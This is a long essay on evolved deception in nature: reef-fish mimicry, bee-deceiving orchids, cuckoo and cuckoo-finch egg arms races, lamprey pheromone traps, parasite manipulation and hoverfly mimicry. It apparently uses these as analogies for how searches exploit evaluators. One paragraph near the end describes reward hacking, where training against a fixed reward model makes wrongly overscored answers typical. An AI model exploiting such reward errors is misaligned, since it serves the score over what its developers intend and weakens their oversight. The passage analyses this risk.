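In *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish*, Pierotti, Wandycz and colleagues (2020) tested whether the prey could be making this mistake. They measured colour at seven places on the bodies of 42 fish and modelled how each would look to two common victims, a goby and a small shrimp. They found no blue-sensitive cells in the goby's eye and assumed that the shrimp has a single visual pigment, which would leave it unable to tell colours apart. A hamlet pauses to aim less than 50 centimetres from its prey, and Pierotti and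 colleagues estimated that the prey has a reasonable chance of escape if it recognises the hamlet at 25 centimetres or more. They set the shrimp's limit of resolution at 7.66 degrees. At 25 centimetres this angle spans about 3.4 centimetres, around a third of a hamlet's length, so the shrimp would miss nearly all the markings a diver sees.

The results supported one of the two proposed pairs. The butter hamlet could pass for the four-eye butterflyfish, but the black hamlet did not match the dusky damselfish. Human observers had found both resemblances convincing, so older lists of mimics compiled by eye may be unreliable. Even for the butter hamlet, there is no direct measure of how often prey fail to flee. Earlier fieldwork in Panama found that butter hamlets made a higher proportion of strikes when swimming with butterflyfish than when alone. That fits aggressive mimicry, though butterflyfish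 might also lead hamlets to good hunting. Pierotti and colleagues suggest that the resemblance may first have protected the hamlet from larger predators, in which case the prey's error was a by-product.

The evidence is more direct for a parasitic beetle whose larvae smell of flowers. According to *The floral illusion*, the larvae give off monoterpenoids, a class of compounds common in floral scent. The larvae are more likely to be imitating flowers than female bees. Some bees use one of these compounds as a sex attractant, but the researchers found no monoterpenoids in either sex of three bee species they examined. In the field, a synthetic blend of the compounds attracted the host bee *Andrena vaga*, whereas the waxy hydrocarbons from the larvae did not. The larvae exploit an attraction to floral scent that bees could hardly give up, because they use it to find food.

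### Did the preference come first?

Floral scent attracted bees long before any beetle imitated it. Sensory traps also exploit an older response, and many of the proposed examples come from courtship. Females of the water mite *Neumania papillator* hunt by sitting still and clutching at prey that make the water vibrate. A courting male trembles his legs near a female at similar frequencies, and she often clutches him. Heather Proctor, who studied the mites in the early 1990s, reasoned that if females mistake males for food, hungry females should clutch more often, and they did. In *The Role of Sexual Selection in the Evolution of Chemical Signals*, Steiger and Stökl (2014) discuss the beewolf, a wasp that hunts honeybees. The male's scent contains a compound that females use to recognise their prey. Steiger and Stökl add that hardly anyone has investigated whether sex pheromones evolve this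 way.

The hungry mites show that the response is to prey, but not that it is older than the courtship. To test which came first, comparative biologists record which living species have the signal and which have the preference, then look for the history on their family tree that requires the fewest gains and losses. Suppose four related species all have the preference but only one has the signal. The simplest history is that their common ancestor had the preference and the signal appeared later, on one branch. If every species with the preference also has the signal, the tree doesn't show which came first. Proctor's tree of related mites was consistent with ambush hunting evolving before the trembling.

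A later family tree cast doubt on the swordtail example. Basolo had found that female platyfish preferred males with artificial swords. This seemed to show that the preference came before the sword, because on the tree then in use the platyfish's ancestors had never had swords. In 1994 Meyer and colleagues published a tree based on DNA in which swords had appeared and disappeared more than once, so platyfish might have had ancestors with swords and simply kept an old preference. Basolo then tested a more distant relative, *Priapella*, which also lacks a sword, and its females preferred swords too. This partly restored the evidence that the preference came first, but because preferences leave no fossils, the inference depends heavily on the tree and on which species someone has tested.

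The same question applies to the sender. In *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008) tested 20 related orchid species from ten genera for alkenes, the hydrocarbons that are often key to the scent of *Ophrys*, and found at least traces in 18. The ancestors of *Ophrys* probably made alkenes before any of them deceived a bee. If so, mimicry of the bees' pheromone could evolve through changes in the amounts of compounds that the plants already produced.

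Some biologists think courtship signals ordinarily start by exploiting preferences that already exist. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, use the term receiver bias for any skewed response, whether it comes from the sense organs, the brain's processing or learning. They argue that a bias is enough to start a signal and drive its exaggeration even if the receiver never evolves in response, and they propose receiver bias as the null model, to be assumed until evidence favours another explanation. If they are right, exploits of this mild kind are extremely common. But a signal that began by exploiting a bias may now carry real information about the male, in which case it is no longer an exploit in the sense used here.

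### Counting species and origins

Deceptive pollination is the easiest kind of exploit to count. *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)* reports it in at least 32 families of flowering plants. It estimates that 6,500 to 8,000 orchid species, around a third of all orchids, are deceptive, and reports sexual deception in at least 22 orchid genera.

These figures support the word "many" in the premise, but they are uncertain. *Deceptive Cypripedium calceolus shares more floral scent compounds with co-flowering rewarding species* puts sexual deception at 38 per cent of deceptive orchids, which would mean roughly 2,500 to 3,000 species on the estimate above. Yet *Identification of (Z)-8-Heptadecene and n-Pentadecane as Electrophysiologically Active Compounds in Ophrys insectifera* refers to only several hundred confirmed cases. Probably many species await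 confirmation, because some large tropical genera are barely studied, and botanists have also inflated the share by concentrating on the orchids that deceive males.

Counting species is also a poor way to judge how often the trick evolved. *Ophrys* has more than 250 species on some counts, though taxonomists dispute the boundaries between many of them. Nearly all deceive male insects, and they probably inherited the deception from one ancestor, so it may have evolved once and then diversified into hundreds of variations. Five Australian *Cryptostylis* species all exploit the same wasp. Two *Caladenia* species also share a wasp, and *Sexually deceptive orchids with distinct flower morphologies elicit different behaviours* reports that males try to mate with the insect-like lip of one and with the sepal tips of the other. This suggests that the males' rule for recognizing a mate is rather loose.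 It is weaker evidence that the deception evolved twice, because the two orchids are close relatives.

Deception has evolved independently far fewer times than there are species that use it. Sexual deception evolved several times on different continents. Biologists usually count seven origins among birds that always leave their eggs for other species to raise: three among the cuckoos and one each among the cowbirds, honeyguides, African finches and ducks.

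The origins of floral deception are also unevenly spread across plant families. About 87 per cent of known deceptive plant species are orchids, and outside the orchids, sexual deception is known only from single reports in the daisy and iris families. Insects visit the flowers of most plant families and have much the same weaknesses wherever they feed, so the difference must lie largely with the plants. Orchids pack their pollen into bundles, so one successful deception can fertilise many seeds, and the relatives of *Ophrys* already made the hydrocarbons needed for sexual deception. Whether a search finds an exploit seems to depend as much on where the search starts as on how exploitable the evaluator is.

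### How long an exploit takes

The first crude version of an exploit and its later refinement may take very different amounts of time to evolve. *Do floral and ecogeographic isolation allow the co‐occurrence of two ecotypes* suggests that scent may attract male pollinators first and that the flower's shape adapts afterwards. Two South African orchids, *Disa atricapilla* and *Disa bivalvata*, look like ordinary flowers that attract pollinators by falsely signalling food, but they attract males sexually by scent. They could be examples of the early stage, though they are living species with long histories of their own rather than ancestral forms.

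A new variation on a deception can appear in one generation. Vereecken, Cozzolino and Schiestl, in *Hybrid floral scent novelty drives pollinator shift in sexually deceptive orchids*, studied a place where two *Ophrys* species meet. The two species normally stay separate because they attract different insects, but their hybrids have a new scent that attracts a new pollinator. Crowding may then favor such a novelty, since Gervasi, Selosse and colleagues (2017), in *Floral scent and species divergence in a pair of sexually deceptive orchids*, confirmed that individual plants in dense patches have low pollination success. Both parent species were already effective at deception, so the hybrids provide little evidence about how long the first deception took to evolve.

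Refinement can also be quick before it stops. Steiger and Stökl describe an experiment in which researchers bred male fruit flies for the blend of body-surface compounds that females prefer. Mating success rose, but progress stopped after seven generations. When the researchers relaxed the selection, about half of the gain disappeared within five more generations. Other demands on the flies must have opposed the preferred blend, because the males had not run out of genetic variation.

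Dates for longer periods come from DNA and are approximate. A family tree that Breitkopf and colleagues published in 2015 places the most rapid bursts of new *Ophrys* species within roughly the last million years. Assuming a plant takes about five years from seed to seed, that is some 200,000 generations, each with a very large number of plants. Evolution spent this time multiplying and refining an existing exploit. Even the date of the first deceptive *Ophrys* would not show how long the exploit took to evolve, because nobody knows how long its ancestors had been producing scents that almost worked.

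Learning can refine a deception faster than selection can. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, usually grows up in fairy-wren nests, and its newly hatched chicks call like fairy-wren chicks. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that when researchers moved cuckoo chicks to thornbill nests, the chicks changed their calls over the nestling period until they closely resembled those of young thornbills. The ability to adjust had evolved, but the chicks found the right call for an unfamiliar host before they left the nest.

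### The missing denominator

To say how readily evolution finds exploits, one would need to know how much searching produced them. Let r be the number of exploits found per unit of search, for instance per billion plants that lived and set seed. Let S be the amount of search, p the share of discoveries that survive to the present, and d the share of the survivors that biologists have recognised. The number on record is then, on average,

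N = r · S · p · d

and only N is known even roughly. Suppose that N is 20 and S is a million units. If biologists know of half of everything that evolution ever found, so that p · d is 0.5, then r is 0.00004. If they know of one discovery in a thousand, r is 0.02, which is 500 times higher. An error in S matters just as much, since r would be ten times smaller if S were ten times larger.

The record of evolved deception is too short because it omits an unknown share of deceivers that went extinct and an unknown share that biologists haven't found. Those that went extinct with their only pollinator left no sign of what they did. Among living deceivers, biologists tended to find the conspicuous ones first. *Ophrys* and *Cryptostylis* came to notice more than a century ago because insects were visibly mating with their flowers. A Swedish research programme began studying *Ophrys* in 1948, and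 the orchid remains the most intensively studied system of its kind. A dull flower that fools a nocturnal gnat could go unnoticed indefinitely.

Uncounted failures distort the picture in the opposite way. Many plants must have produced odd scents that attracted nothing, and lineages that stopped making nectar without an adequate substitute may have died out. These failures belong in S, but nobody can count them, so a reader who sees only the successful orchids will tend to think the search was easier than it was.

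The record is strong evidence that exploits exist in many sensory systems and that a search without foresight can reach them, provided that crude early versions already bring some benefit. The traces of alkenes and the wasps that show both feeding and mating behavior on *Caladenia robinsonii* make such a path plausible. The record therefore supports the premise that evolution has found many exploits in total, but it cannot show that evolution finds them often for the amount of searching it does. More examples would increase N without helping to estimate r.

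## When the evaluator evolves too

The only exploits we see in nature are those that still work, even though the animals they fool have had time to adapt. An animal that loses offspring to a deceiver leaves fewer descendants than one that avoids the mistake, so selection acts on the evaluator as well as on the exploit. Biologists have studied this most closely in the hosts of brood parasites, birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. A researcher can put a strange egg in a nest and check a few days later whether the host has kept it.

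### Eggs that hosts throw out

Recognising and removing foreign eggs is the most common defence against brood parasites, according to *Experimental Shifts in Intraclutch Egg Color Variation Do Not Affect Egg Rejection*. Soler found in 2014 that about 63 per cent of commonly exploited host species reject more than 90 per cent of foreign eggs, which leaves more than a third without an effective defence.

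The defence conflicts with many birds' older habit of rolling stray eggs back into the nest, as gulls did with Baerends's dummies. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts*, studied what cuckoo hosts do with foreign eggs outside the nest cup. The hosts retrieved some eggs, ignored some and rejected others. Species under heavier parasitism more often and more quickly rejected eggs unlike their own, while closer mimicry by the parasite made retrieval more likely. Retrieval, which other birds do quite readily, has become conditional in cuckoo hosts.

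When hosts reject foreign eggs, selection favours parasites whose eggs look like the host's, and this mimicry favours hosts whose eggs are hard to copy. A female's own eggs can become more alike, so that a parasite's egg stands out, or the eggs of different females can become more different, so that no one parasite egg matches them all. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* (Caves, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) reports that hosts do one or the other.

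A host with distinctive eggs may not need to be very discriminating. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared three hosts of the cuckoo finch, an African brood parasite. The species with the most varied eggs was the worst at telling foreign eggs from its own, and the species with the least varied eggs was the best. Testing only how finely each species discriminates would therefore give the wrong ranking of how easy they are to fool. The form of the variation may matter too. The eggs of the zitting cisticola, one of the finch's hosts, fall into six distinct types to the human eye. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* uses field data and models to argue that such categories can help a host make fewer mistakes.

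Parasites can respond without improving their mimicry. *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy* reports that cuckoos pick nests whose eggs resemble their own. A sender that can choose among evaluators only needs an exploit that works on some of them.

### Forty years of eggs from one district

The cuckoo finch's main host, the tawny-flanked prinia, has perhaps the most varied eggs of any bird species. Each female lays one type of egg all her life, but between females the background colour ranges from white through blue and brick red to olive green, with many kinds of markings. Cuckoo finches try to parasitise at least 19 per cent of prinia nests at a site in southern Zambia. Unlike the cuckoos above, they do not look for nests with eggs like their own, so they lose many eggs and depend on an occasional chance match.

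John Colebrook-Robjent collected eggs there from 1969 to 2002, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, and Claire Spottiswoode sampled the same area in 2007–2009. In *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012) used the two collections to see how far the eggs had changed. They compared the colour of 128 older and 304 recent prinia eggs, and of 30 older and 58 recent cuckoo finch eggs. They measured the light each shell reflected and calculated how strongly it would stimulate the four types of colour-sensitive cone in a bird's eye, using data from the blue tit because nobody had measured a prinia's eye.

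The eggs of both species had become more varied in colour. The range of colours was 5.4 times larger for the prinia and 7.3 times larger for the cuckoo finch, though part of the increase is due to sample size, because a bigger collection will include more unusual eggs. When Spottiswoode and Stevens drew samples of equal size from each period, the range still grew nearly fourfold for both species. The average difference between two prinia eggs rose in every equal-sized comparison. For the cuckoo finch, the rise was statistically significant in only 57 per cent of them, so the evidence that the parasite diversified is weaker. The most common colours also changed, with olive eggs becoming much more frequent among the prinias and the cuckoo finches switching from mostly red eggs to mostly blue ones.

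Spottiswoode and Stevens then compared parasite eggs with host eggs from the same period and from the other one. If parasites track their hosts, their eggs should match those of contemporary hosts best. Older prinia eggs were closer in colour to older cuckoo finch eggs than to recent ones. Recent prinia eggs were also closer to recent parasite eggs, but the difference was barely significant and held up in only about a quarter of the equal-sized samples. Contemporary eggs matched better in the older collection, which suggests that the hosts have been diversifying faster than the parasites can follow. The results for markings were mixed. The parasites seem to be getting better at copying the markings' contrast and placement, but worse at copying their size and how much of the shell they cover.

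The way the parasite inherits its egg type may be slowing its evolution of new patterns. Cuckoo finches inherit egg type only from their mothers, according to *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law*. This keeps a lineage that specialises in prinias intact when its females mate with males from other lineages, but it prevents the reshuffling of genes that would produce new patterns. Prinias inherit egg type from both parents, so they can generate new combinations more easily.

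The study is correlational, and it had no parasite-free population of prinias for comparison. Museum eggs can fade, although fading would not turn red eggs blue. *Beyond genes‐for‐behaviour* points out that biologists have mostly assumed, rather than shown, that the traits involved in these contests are heritable. The reverse case provides some supporting evidence. In 2005, David Lahti found that birds' eggs had become less varied within a few centuries after the birds escaped their parasites.

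Pigments limit how extreme an egg's colour can be, so the colours cannot keep spreading at this rate for long. Spottiswoode and Stevens suspect that they cycle, with neither side steadily improving. Hosts with unusual eggs do well until parasites catch up with them. By then few parasites lay average-looking eggs, so a host with an average egg is safe again. Neither collection contained any eggs of average colour, which would fit a cycle in its outward phase. In that case, prinias are well defended against current forgeries, but an old forgery might work again once the hosts' eggs have changed.

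### When accepting a foreign egg pays

A host that rejects eggs sometimes throws out its own by mistake or breaks one while removing another. Whether it should reject a doubtful egg therefore depends on how likely the egg is to be foreign and how much harm each kind of error does.

Suppose that 80 per cent of parasite eggs and 10 per cent of the host's own eggs look ambiguous. These numbers are invented. The table shows 1,000 eggs at two levels of parasitism.

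| | 5% of eggs foreign | 20% of eggs foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous parasite eggs | 40 of 50 | 160 of 200 |
| Ambiguous host eggs | 95 of 950 | 80 of 800 |
| Probability that an ambiguous egg is foreign | 40/135 = 0.30 | 160/240 = 0.67 |
| Rejection pays if its benefit exceeds the cost of an error by a factor of | 95/40 = 2.4 | 80/160 = 0.5 |

At 5 per cent parasitism, a host that throws out every ambiguous egg destroys 95 of its own to remove 40 foreign ones. This is worthwhile only if removing a foreign egg gains the host more than 2.4 times what it loses by destroying one of its own. At 20 per cent, rejection is worthwhile even if that gain is only a little over half the loss. The eggs' appearance and the host's eyesight are the same in both cases.

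The same calculation gives the level of parasitism at which the host should change its policy. Let h be the share of parasite eggs that look ambiguous, f the share of the host's own that do, and k the benefit of a correct rejection divided by the cost of a mistaken one. The two policies do equally well when the foreign share of eggs is

p* = f / (f + k·h)

With f = 0.1, h = 0.8 and k = 1, p* is 11 per cent. When parasitism is below that level, hosts that accept ambiguous eggs raise more young, and parasites become more common. When it is above that level, hosts that reject ambiguous eggs do better, and parasites lose more of their eggs. Parasitism should therefore settle near 11 per cent or cycle around it, provided that the parasite depends mainly on this host. The exploit persists, and a host cannot do better by changing its policy unless it can also reduce the ambiguity.

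A host of the common cuckoo may lose one egg by a mistaken rejection, but it loses its whole brood if it accepts a cuckoo. If k is 4, p* falls to 3 per cent, and rejection is worthwhile at 5 per cent after all. Better mimicry raises p*, because the host will suspect more of its own eggs when the parasite's look more like them. If 40 per cent of its own eggs look ambiguous, p* rises from 3 to 11 per cent. The prinias' varied eggs lower p* by making a foreign egg easier to recognise.

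The threshold can also evolve. Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, conclude that learning by hosts favours both better egg mimicry and a narrower range of eggs that hosts accept.

Ambiguity cannot explain every exploit that persists. Dunnocks lay plain blue eggs yet accept cuckoo eggs that look nothing like them. A common explanation is that cuckoos began laying in dunnock nests too recently for dunnocks to have evolved a defence. A biologist cannot tell which explanation is right just by seeing a host accept a foreign egg, because a host at equilibrium and a host that has not yet evolved a defence may behave the same way.

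A good defence can also keep a later one from evolving. A host that removes cuckoo eggs rarely has to deal with a cuckoo chick, so selection for recognising chicks is weak. *Ejecting chick cheats* calls this the "rarer enemy" effect. It also notes that gerygones, small songbirds known for throwing out cuckoo chicks, accept the cuckoo's eggs. The effect may help explain why reed warblers, which reject many odd eggs, respond so readily to a cuckoo chick's calls.

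### A trap that became a reliable signal

Receivers sometimes keep responding to a deceptive signal. Sea lampreys are fish that swim up rivers to spawn. Adults follow the scent of larvae, which live in suitable streams. The larvae release a compound called 3kPZS. Mature males also release it, at a high rate, and it draws females towards their nests. Related lampreys respond to 3kPZS outside mating even though their males do not use it as a sex pheromone, so the response to larvae probably came first and males exploited it.

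The trap is a problem for females because larvae live just downstream of the spawning grounds, and sometimes among them, and an ovulated female has only a few days to a week to find a male. Buchinger, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *A pheromone antagonist liberates female sea lamprey from a sensory trap*, found that females tell larvae from males by the ratio of a second compound, PZS, to 3kPZS. Larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, while males release less. PZS weakens the response of a female's sense of smell to 3kPZS, and removes her preference for it when the mixture contains at least as much PZS as 3kPZS. When the researchers mixed the two compounds in the proportions they had measured in larvae and males, females distinguished between the mixtures as they did between the natural odours.

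A female therefore attends to the ratio of the two compounds. The signal is no longer an exploit, because it now leads her to a real male. In *Female sea lamprey shift orientation toward a conspecific chemical cue* (2016), females became more strongly drawn to 3kPZS as they matured and lost their preference for the odour of young lampreys.

In *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* (2024), Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues tested whether females already make the same distinction while migrating. For each trial, they put electronic tags in 15 to 18 females and released them in a Michigan river, about 250 metres downstream of where an island divides the stream. A pump added a different odour to each channel, and antennas recorded which one each fish entered. Migrating females were attracted both to mixtures with the larval ratio of ten parts PZS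 to one part 3kPZS and to mixtures with the male ratio of one part PZS to a hundred parts 3kPZS. When offered both, they showed no preference.

This result fits the logic of the rejection threshold. A migrating female that follows a male's scent still swims upstream towards a place where lampreys spawn, so the confusion does her little harm. Females do discriminate during spawning, when the same confusion would waste their limited time. But only 31 of the 140 females in the main comparison entered either channel, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference. Migrating females also preferred the complete natural odour of larvae to that of males. Fissette and colleagues attribute this to other attractive substances in the larval odour, but they tested only whether females use PZS to tell the two sources of 3kPZS apart, so they cannot rule out that females use another compound.

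A similar result evolved differently in splitfins, a family of freshwater fish. Males have a yellow tail band that resembles a damselfly larva, and females that mistake it for food hunt less efficiently. Females evolved a higher threshold for responding to the band, and males evolved a more conspicuous one. Eventually females stopped treating the band as food, though they still seem to use it to judge males.

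The female lamprey's solution also gives people a way to fool her. Sea lampreys are invasive in the Great Lakes, and *Synergistic behavioral antagonists of a sex pheromone reduce reproduction* describes a synthetic relative of PZS that makes females less attracted to 3kPZS. Females use PZS to avoid mistaking larvae for males, so a compound that imitates it can lead them to pass over real males.

### Do brains carry defences against parasites?

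Cuckoos and lampreys deceive a receiver with misleading signals, but some parasites change how the receiver's nervous system works. The jewel wasp injects venom into a cockroach's brain. The cockroach then lets the wasp bite off its antennae, follows the wasp to the nest and stays still while the larvae eat it. Crickets infected by hairworms jump into water, where the worms breed. *Invisible Designers* (Del Giudice, 2019) cites reviews that estimate such manipulation evolved independently at least 20 times. Fossil ants suggest that fungi and parasitic worms were already manipulating their hosts 30 to 50 million years ago.

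Del Giudice argues that parasites' attacks over such a long period must have shaped brains, and that biologists have studied the parasites' methods while almost ignoring the hosts' defences. He describes four kinds of defence. A host can keep parasites and their chemicals out, for instance with the blood-brain barrier. It can require more of a chemical signal than a small parasite has the resources to produce. It can make its internal signals harder to copy, perhaps by releasing hormones in timed pulses or using several substances together. And it can make its behaviour robust, so that controlling one pathway is not enough to manipulate it.

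Parasites are well known to alter their hosts' behaviour, and experiments have identified some of the methods. Injecting serotonin into gammarids, small crustaceans, reproduces the behaviour that parasitic worms cause in them. Rodents seem harder to control chemically. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* can make rats lose their fear of cat odour, and it raises dopamine in the brain, but raising a rodent's dopamine artificially has, if anything, the opposite effect. This could mean that rodents have a defence against simple chemical interference, as Del Giudice suggests, or only that the parasite also acts through other substances. In a 2012 model by Chastain and colleagues, the time a parasite needs to break a host's internal code can rise steeply, in some cases exponentially, as the code becomes more complex. They built the model to explain the immune system, and Del Giudice extends the reasoning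 to brains.

The claim that features of the brain evolved *because* of manipulation is still conjecture, and Del Giudice calls his hypotheses "necessarily speculative". Pulsed signals also resist noise and may save energy, and spare pathways also protect against injury, so the presence of these features is poor evidence that they evolved to resist parasites. Experimental evolution could provide a better test. In a 2019 study, Hafer-Hahmann selected parasitic flatworms for stronger or weaker manipulation, and the worms responded quickly. Del Giudice proposes an equivalent experiment on hosts, in which researchers would add or remove a parasite and see whether resistance evolves.

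He also offers an explanation for why the most elaborate manipulation occurs in small animals such as ants and snails, and why no case in humans has been established as an adaptation. A large brain can support layers of defence that a tiny parasite cannot overcome. But people now have few predators, so a parasite that needs its host to be eaten would gain little by controlling a person. The absence of established cases in humans may therefore reflect strong defences or how little parasites would gain.

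Two parts of his argument apply even if the history is wrong. First, defences should not evolve where manipulation is rare, where it does the host little harm, or where the defence is too great a burden. The egg threshold follows the same logic. Second, every added safeguard is another part that can fail or be attacked, as with the lamprey's use of PZS.

### Evaluators with no history of defence

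Biologists' findings about receivers that evolve defences support two opposite readings of the natural record. On one reading, coevolution has made evaluators harder to fool. An exploit that still works on a prinia has got past a defence that stops most forgeries, so the record understates how easily a searcher could fool an evaluator that never changes. On the other, the surviving exploits are too rare or too mild to be worth defending against. Selection has removed the worst ones, so anyone who judges the danger by those that remain, such as an orchid that wastes two seconds of a bee's time, sees only tolerable nuisances.

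Evaluators that have had no chance to evolve a defence help to decide between these. Biologists call it an *evolutionary trap* when a sudden change in the environment makes a formerly useful response harmful. In the best-known example, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in 1983 that males of a large brown beetle in Western Australia, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light rather like a female's wing covers. Males stayed on the bottles until someone removed them, and ants attacked at least one. Mayflies find water by the way its surface polarises light. A dry asphalt road can polarise light more strongly than a stream does, so females lay eggs on the road, where the eggs die.

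In both cases the deceptive object was human-made, but a natural signal can have the same effect on a receiver that has never encountered it. Chestnut lampreys are native to the Great Lakes region, and their ancestors lived apart from sea lampreys. *Pheromone pollution from invasive sea lamprey misguides a native confamilial* (2020) describes a field test in which every female chestnut lamprey chose the odour of male sea lampreys over that of males of her own species. The scent had evolved to attract female sea lampreys, and it attracted the chestnut lampreys without further refinement.

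These cases favour the first reading, since nobody designed the bottle to attract beetles and it did so without any search to improve it. Like the natural record, they are a biased sample, because people notice the bottle with a beetle on it and not the cans, tyres and bags that beetles ignore. But a history of conflict does not protect an evaluator against every kind of exploit, and against a new kind, a coevolved evaluator may do little better than a beetle. Prinias may be ready only for current forgeries, and reed warblers that inspect eggs carefully will still feed a cuckoo chick.

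The second reading is right that many of the surviving exploits are rare, but rare exploits can still be severe, as the cuckoo's hosts show. The damage is limited because cuckoos are uncommon, and they stay uncommon partly because hosts reject more eggs when there are more cuckoos. If the hosts' policy were fixed, nothing on their side would stop parasitism from rising. With the invented numbers above, an ambiguous egg has a 30 per cent chance of being foreign at 5 per cent parasitism and an 89 per cent chance at 50 per cent. Accepting such eggs would then be ruinous, even though it was sensible when parasitism was low.

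Training an AI system against a fixed reward model can produce this kind of change in frequency, because it makes high-scoring answers more common even when the scores are wrong. A type of answer that the reward model scores too highly may be so rare in ordinary text that developers reasonably ignore it, but it may become typical during training. The hosts' response keeps the cuckoo rare, but a fixed reward model has no similar response unless its developers notice the error and repair it.

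## Costs and bodily limits of deceptive signals

An exploit can stay crude or rare because of limits on the sender as well as the receiver's defences. The sender has to grow the signal, spend energy on it and often carry it for life. The signal may also attract enemies or interfere with something else the sender needs to do. When researchers bred fruit flies for an attractive scent, conflicts of this kind probably stopped the flies from improving further.

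### A frog call that also attracts bats

A male túngara frog's call starts with a "whine" of about 0.4 seconds that falls in pitch, and he can follow it with one or more "chucks" of 10 to 20 milliseconds each. Males of the related species *Physalaemus coloradorum* don't add chucks. *Cadences of the collective* reports that females find calls with chucks five times as attractive as whines alone. A chuck is so much shorter than the whine that it probably adds little to the energy a call takes. The greater drawback is that listeners other than females can hear the call too.

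Fringe-lipped bats hunt túngara frogs by the sound of their calls. Leavell, Aparicio and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sexual signals and defensive strategies elicits receiver-dependent shifts in attractiveness*, cite an experiment with pairs of calling males in which the proportion of chucks explained 84 per cent of the variation in females' preferences and 74 per cent in bats'. On these figures, a male can hardly use chucks to attract more females without attracting more bats too. Animals that signal by sound commonly face this problem and run a higher risk of interception than other signallers, according to *Host Call Frequency Drives Attractiveness to an Eavesdropping Micropredator*.

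Calling male frogs also attract blood-sucking midges, sometimes hundreds in half an hour. Swatting at them with his legs takes time away from a male's calling. An average male makes about 0.5 calls a second. In *Ripple effects in a communication network*, the recording that represented a male swatting every two seconds had 0.34 calls a second, about a third fewer.

Leavell and colleagues played recordings to 32 female frogs and five bats, which chose between an average male and one whose calling and swatting were copied from a real frog. When the copied male's call rate was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a female chose him were 2.6 times as high, and the odds that a bat did were 1.4 times as high. Swatting makes ripples in the water, which put females off but made no difference to bats. The number of chucks had no detectable effect on either. Leavell and colleagues suggest that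 the ripples, which many earlier experiments left out, may have changed how the animals responded. Another possible reason is that their average male already gave one chuck per call. The experiment therefore mostly tested the effect of extra chucks, and is weak evidence against the large advantage of having any.

A male can avoid some of these harms by choosing when to signal. All males can produce chucks, and they typically do so when they hear a rival or when a fertile female is present, according to *Environmental conditions limit attractiveness of a complex sexual signal*. A male can also call immediately after another male. According to *Amphibian Strategies Against Attacks by Flies*, midges then hear both calls as coming from the first male and mostly attack him, while the second male remains just as attractive to females.

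### Why crude mimics survive

Hoverflies are harmless, but many have the yellow and black colours of wasps, which they cannot shed when the colours stop being useful. These hoverflies are a standard example of *Batesian mimicry*, the resemblance of a harmless animal to one that predators avoid. Some are almost perfect copies. Others are so crude that they match no particular wasp or bee, as *Ecological and Evolutionary Processes Drive the Origin and Maintenance of Imperfect Mimicry* notes.

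Crude mimics get some protection from predators, but more accurate ones usually get more. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* describes experiments from 1935 in which Mostler found that birds raised in captivity avoided fairly crude mimics offered after an encounter with a wasp. *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* reports that predators generally attack inaccurate mimics more often than accurate ones, though less often than flies that do not mimic anything. The advantage of accuracy raises the question of why crude mimics have not improved.

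Perhaps a fly's body cannot become much more like a wasp's without losing something the fly needs. Alternatively, predators may attend to only a few features, so that errors in the rest do not matter. Or selection may have relaxed because the predator is already fooled. This last explanation follows the same logic as a host's decision about an ambiguous egg. Let b be the value to a bird of eating a fly, c the cost of attacking a wasp, and p the probability that an insect with a given appearance is a wasp. Attacking gains the bird (1 − p)·b − p·c on average, so it should leave the insect alone when

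p > b / (b + c)

If a sting harms a predator ten times as much as eating a fly benefits it, the predator does better to avoid any insect with more than a 1/11 chance, or about 9 per cent, of being a wasp. A fly that looks only slightly like a wasp is then safe, and a closer resemblance would gain it nothing. If the harm only equals the benefit, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and crude mimics get eaten.

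Researchers need artificial insects to measure how much hoverflies would gain from mimicking wasps more closely than any living hoverfly does. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) made such insects for *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*. They photographed real flies and wasps from 36 angles, built digital models, blended the models in steps of 25 per cent and printed the results in colour. To human eyes, the best of these looked considerably more like a wasp than any living hoverfly does.

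Wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge learned that a plastic fly on the lid of a dish meant a mealworm inside, and a plastic wasp meant an empty dish. After three weeks, 88 per cent of the first dishes they opened had flies on the lid. Taylor and colleagues then added dishes marked with blends of fly and wasp, all containing mealworms. Within about ten days the birds were leaving the wasps until last. They could tell even the blends that were 75 per cent wasp from the wasps, although they opened those blends later than ones that were 50 per cent wasp or less.

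This rules out the idea that hoverfly mimicry has stopped improving because birds already cannot tell hoverflies from wasps, but relaxed selection remains possible. A bird that opened the wrong dish lost only a little time, so c in the formula was close to zero. If the same birds risked being stung, they might avoid even crude mimics that they can tell from wasps.

Taylor and colleagues trained 30 domestic chicks in a similar way and varied colour, size, shape and pattern separately. The chicks attacked everything, but hesitated longer before attacking a wasp (a median of 1.28 seconds, against 0.86 for a fly). Colour had the strongest effect on this delay, followed by size, although the fly and the wasp differed by only 2 millimetres in length. Shape and pattern had weaker effects. A hoverfly with the right colours may therefore gain much of the available protection despite its thick waist.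 *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* (Rubin and Kawahara, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which blue tits also relied on colour more than on pattern or shape.

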